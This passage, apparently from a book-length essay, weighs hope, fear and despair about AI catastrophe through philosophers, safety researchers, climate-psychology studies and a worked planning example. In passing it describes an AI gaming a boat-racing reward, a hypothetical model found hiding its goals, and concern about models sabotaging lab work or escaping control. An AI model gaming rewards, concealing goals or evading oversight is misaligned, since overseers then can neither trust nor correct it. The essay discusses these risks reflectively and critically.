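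A young researcher choosing a risky project in AI safety is in a good position to take this advice, because hundreds of others are making similar bets and most can fail without hurting anybody. A company that bets on controlling a superintelligence can't try again if it loses, and most of what it is risking belongs to other people. Hope would draw its managers' attention to the diseases AI might cure and away from the possible loss. Bovens thinks fear is the remedy for bad gambles because it draws attention to what people could lose. A regulator could ask a hopeful executive what she would do differently if she were less hopeful. If she would do nothing differently, her hope isn't making anyone safer.

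### When despair would be rational

McKinnon treats despair as the loss of hope that comes from judging an aim impossible or extremely unlikely. Sometimes the judgement is correct, and the person is better off without the aim. Despair is tragic only when the aim is worth having and the person gave it up because she misjudged the odds. By this standard, Owen's despair about survival is a mistake, because a 70% chance of survival is not at all unlikely. Despair would be justified if Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate of catastrophe is right.

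People who despair of survival needn't give up all effort. McKinnon told The Irish Times (2022) that better and worse options remain however bad things get. She imagined the last few thousand people on a ravaged island, whose leaders could burn everything in one enormous bonfire or share it so that some people lived. People who survived a permanent loss of control to AI might also have better and worse ways to live. Extinction would leave no such choices, but people who were sure it was coming could still choose how to treat each other until then.

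How much effort makes sense depends partly on how much that effort can change the outcome. Suppose some piece of work doubles the odds of survival (the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe).

| Chance of survival before | After the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| 70% | 82% | 12 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |

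Nobody doubles the odds alone, but smaller improvements follow the same pattern. Work on survival therefore achieves most when the outcome is in real doubt, and someone nearly certain of catastrophe can reasonably work less and spend more time with her children. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance of survival seemed closer to 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

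Philosophers who write about climate change mostly consider despair irrational, according to *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown*. Menges and Altehenger (2025), in *The Value of Climate Despair*, disagree in part. They describe despair as an intense, painful emotion in which a great loss appears very likely, certain or already past. They think it can be accurate, as when a woman from the Pacific atoll of Kiritimati expects rising seas to make her home uninhabitable. It can also give people a "reflective break", they argue, in which they rearrange their values and find new strategies. They don't claim that anyone ought to despair.

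On Menges and Altehenger's account, despair about AI would fit the facts only if a catastrophe were very likely. At 30%, fear seems to fit better. But people can already lose things that matter to them because of AI. In 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers reports that one of Tsimerman's two reasons was that he saw little future for the kind of research he liked. Whether or not Tsimerman felt despair, he responded to a loss by finding another use for his abilities, which is what Menges and Altehenger hope a reflective break can help people do.

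A hope may also be worth keeping when it achieves nothing. Blöser and Stahl (2017) argue in *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity* that hope can be rational even if it isn't a means to something else, because some hopes are part of who a person is. A mother who puts the risk at 95% might keep hoping that her children will grow old because she couldn't stop without becoming a different sort of parent. She isn't deceiving herself as long as the hope doesn't change her estimate.

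### How worried people talk about hope

Some people in AI safety use "hope" to mean the mistake that the belief test is meant to catch. *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* lists three ways to stay motivated when survival looks very unlikely. People can change their psychology, which is hard. They can change their beliefs, which the post calls "hope" and describes as a popular trick among people who expect doom. Or they can change their goals, as Yudkowsky proposed.

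Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" strategy was meant to keep people working without pretending that they were likely to succeed. A person earns one point of dignity for each doubling of the odds of survival, whether that raises the chance from 50% to 67% or from 1% to 2%, so she can achieve her goal even if humanity dies. Yudkowsky thought that a good enough effort might even save everyone, but he advised people not to set their hearts on it.

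This can mislead people who care about the points themselves. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. One plan is sure to raise it to 2%, which earns one point. A long shot has a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 20%, and otherwise does nothing. If people count points only after seeing the result, the long shot earns 4.6 points when it works, so it averages less than half a point. But it gives an overall survival chance of 2.9%, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants people to live. Yudkowsky would probably doubt the one in ten, because he thinks ambitious schemes in this field nearly always work less well than they do on paper.

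Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* argues that Yudkowsky's framing is depressing and demotivating, even if he is right about the odds. In card games, an out is a card that could still win you the game, and a losing player should play so as to win if it turns up. Ladish's framing seems healthier for most people because the aim is still to survive. But it can tempt a player to forget her other outs and stake everything on one card, which repeats the planner's mistake.

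In *Are you just pessimistic?*, on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their view comes from a gloomy temperament. They say they are more optimistic than most people about nuclear power, biotechnology and human nature, and worry less than most about nuclear war. They hope humanity can stop the development of superintelligence, and think people could build it safely with much more time. Their views on other subjects are decent evidence that they aren't pessimistic in general, but someone can be optimistic about everything else and still be biased about the subject he has built his career on.

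They also argue that the existence of both happy and frightening stories about AI is no reason to settle on a middling probability. Someone could write hundreds of stories that end with exactly eight whales left, all of them purple, and that outcome would be no more likely. They are right that counting stories is a bad method, but this doesn't show that a good future with AI is as unlikely as eight purple whales, and their opponents dispute that it is.

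Zac Hatfield-Dodds had left his PhD to work on safety at Anthropic when he published *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* in 2023. He wrote that despair is worthless, in itself and as a means to anything else. His reasons for hope included unexpectedly good results from training language models to be helpful and harmless, and progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He also thought that if one major lab saw something very frightening, the others would agree to pause, which might gain 6 to 24 months. He concluded that nobody had enough evidence to be highly confident of doom, meaning that AI would disempower all humans this century.

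A reader asked Hatfield-Dodds for a second list, of the truths he had left out because they didn't encourage hope. He replied that hope is an attitude to the facts and not a claim about them. He found a 95% chance of human extinction in his lifetime credible, and a p(doom) of about 90% more credible than one of about 10%. He put the chance that interpretability tools would be good enough in time at between 0% and 40%. This is a good way to pass the belief test, because he could state the bad news when asked.

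His remark doesn't quite describe his essay, though, because the reasons he listed are factual claims that can turn out to be wrong. For example, he hoped that developers could limit or avoid outcome-based training, which rewards a model for its results rather than how it reached them. Companies have since relied heavily on it to build reasoning models. Someone whose hope rested on that point should have raised her estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but could have kept hoping.

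*Have we already lost?*, an early 2026 post, argues that the AI safety community has not passed the point after which doom is likely and out of its control. Its reasons are that most people who work on AI don't want to die, the American public distrusts the technology (mostly because of jobs and electricity), and government safety institutes still exist. Methods for controlling models have also worked on more capable models than some people expected, and when the post was written, nobody had seen models deliberately sabotage a lab's work.

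Commenters questioned several of these points. One asked what a European leader could do to slow down an American company, and suggested that the Netherlands could at least refuse to supply the machines that make advanced chips. The evidence about control is also weaker now, because the Hugging Face hack came a few months later. The hack wasn't sabotage of a lab, but the same paragraph written today would probably need to mention it.

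In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) calls himself an optimist about how fast AI will develop and about people's ability to align it, but says he is also "deeply afraid". His optimism includes expecting that very powerful AI can be built soon, which many of the people in this chapter would consider bad news. His fear goes back to 2016, when OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game. The AI learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. He thinks that a language model trained to seem helpful presents the same problem.

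The action test matters for someone in Clark's position, whose company is building the thing he fears. He told his audience to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. This is more useful than asking the public to share his hope, because people can check whether a company publishes the data. But that demand doesn't address the objection that Anthropic shouldn't be building such systems at all.

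Some people think the gloom is mistaken. *Success without dignity* replies to Yudkowsky that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their view is comforting, but they would fail the belief test for wishful thinking only if they held it for that reason.

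Gloom can also spread without new evidence. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) describes an "existential mood", a public feeling that rests on assumed answers to questions such as how likely extinction is. One such mood followed physicists' discovery in the 1850s that the Earth must eventually become uninhabitable. They were right, but the date was so remote that nobody had a reason to live differently. The essay's title is how a political scientist answered "how are you?" in about 2017, years before most people had heard of p(doom).

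### What psychologists have measured

Most of the evidence about hope and action comes from research on climate change. The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala distinguishes constructive hope, which is confidence that people can limit climate change by acting together, from hope based on denying that it is serious. *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* summarises her results. People with more constructive hope do more for the environment and support climate policies more, while people whose hope rests on denial do less.

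Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, combined 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change. Engagement included behaviour, intentions, support for policies and looking for information. The table gives the average correlation between engagement and some kinds of hope. The last column converts each correlation into the share of the more hopeful half of people who are also in the more engaged half, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. That share would be 50% if hope and engagement were unrelated.

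| What people feel hopeful about | Studies | Correlation | Share also more engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions they can take, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 | 63% |
| A goal or a solution | 13 | 0.26 | 58% |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Climate change not being a serious problem | 5 | −0.40 | 37% |

Two of the five studies in the last row surveyed Swedish high school students, the group Ojala has studied most. The results fit the action test well, since people who are hopeful about something they can do tend to do it. But the surveys measured hope and engagement at the same time, so they can't show whether hope leads people to join a campaign or joining one makes them hopeful. And people who think climate change is harmless have little reason to act, whether or not they feel hopeful.

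Experiments are better evidence of cause, but their effects are weaker. Geiger and colleagues collected 33 attempts to raise hope, mostly with short messages. The average effect on engagement was 0.08 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen person who received the hopeful treatment would be more engaged than one who didn't about 52% of the time. The most common kind of message, which said that society could solve the problem, had no reliable effect.

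Two longer programmes, a training course and a computer simulation, had a much larger effect, 0.49, or about 64% in the same comparison. But neither had a control group. The researchers compared participants before and after, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard, so some of the change may have other causes.

It isn't even clear that hope was what raised engagement. When Geiger and colleagues left out one unusual study, the treatments that raised hope most were no better at raising engagement. In another set of experiments, the link between hope and engagement disappeared or reversed after the researchers controlled for people's sense that they could make a difference. In a Canadian study of university students, the most effective message combined a warning of serious losses with something people could do about them, although a more positive version made the students more hopeful. Clark's speech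 has roughly that form, since it is frightening and then asks for something specific.

Climate scientists may be a closer match for AI researchers than students are. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* describes a project that twice invited climate scientists to write letters about their feelings. Some of their hope was "logic based", tied to specific improvements they had noticed. Some was "wishful", a desire for change with no idea of how it might happen. The scientists mentioned hope or optimism 48 times in the first round and 71 times in the second, but the logic-based kind declined. These are only counts of words in letters, but they suggest that people can keep talking about hope after they have run out of reasons for it.

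People interviewed in Poland for *A wise person plants a tree* said they needed hope to protect their mental health and keep going, but disapproved of the naive hope that technology would solve climate change without sacrifice. Their hope was strongest when they talked about protests, and climate summits made them feel worse.

This research carries over to AI only partly. Almost all of it involves students or the general public, mostly in rich countries, and only one study in the meta-analysis looked at committed activists. The research also measures whether people act but not whether their actions help. Ordinary people have obvious ways to act on climate change, such as flying less, while someone worried about AI may not know where to start. The studies therefore give some support for offering people a specific task, like Leah's, and much less for telling them that everything may turn out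 fine.

The biggest difference is that scientists agree that climate change is serious, so hope that rests on denying it contradicts the evidence, whereas experts disagree about the risk from AI. A person who puts that risk at 0.1% may be hopeful because he is in denial, as some of the Swedish students were, or because he weighed the arguments and reached a low number. The correlation of −0.40 doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

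### Keeping the estimate, the hope and the plan apart

Anyone who wants to apply the two tests regularly can write down three things separately, with a date, and note what would justify changing each. Leah's record might look like this.

| | Entry for December 2026 | Good reasons to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 30% chance that AI kills most people or takes permanent control by 2050, if governments do about as much as they do now | New evidence about AI, or about what governments and companies will do |
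| Hope | Companies have to report escapes, and the first serious one leads to proper inspections | It becomes certain or impossible, or she no longer wants it |
| Plan | Two evenings a week on the reporting rule until the vote in June | It isn't working, it costs too much, or she finds something more useful to do |

In February, independent testers find that a widely used model has been hiding its goals. Leah raises her estimate to 40%. Her hope stays the same, because inspections are still possible and she still wants them. The news makes the rule easier to explain to other members of parliament, so she also keeps her plan.

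In April she is exhausted, and catches herself thinking that the risk must be more like 60%. She has learned nothing about AI since February, so she keeps her estimate at 40%. Exhaustion is a good reason to change her plans, though, so she cuts her work on the rule to one evening a week.

In June parliament rejects the rule. The vote is some evidence about how governments will respond, so she raises her estimate slightly, to 42%. Her plan has failed, and she has to choose another or take the summer off. She can still hope for inspections, since parliament may vote differently after a serious escape.

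Daniel could keep the same kind of record. His bad nights would be a good reason to stop reading about AI after dinner, but they wouldn't justify writing down an estimate of 10%.
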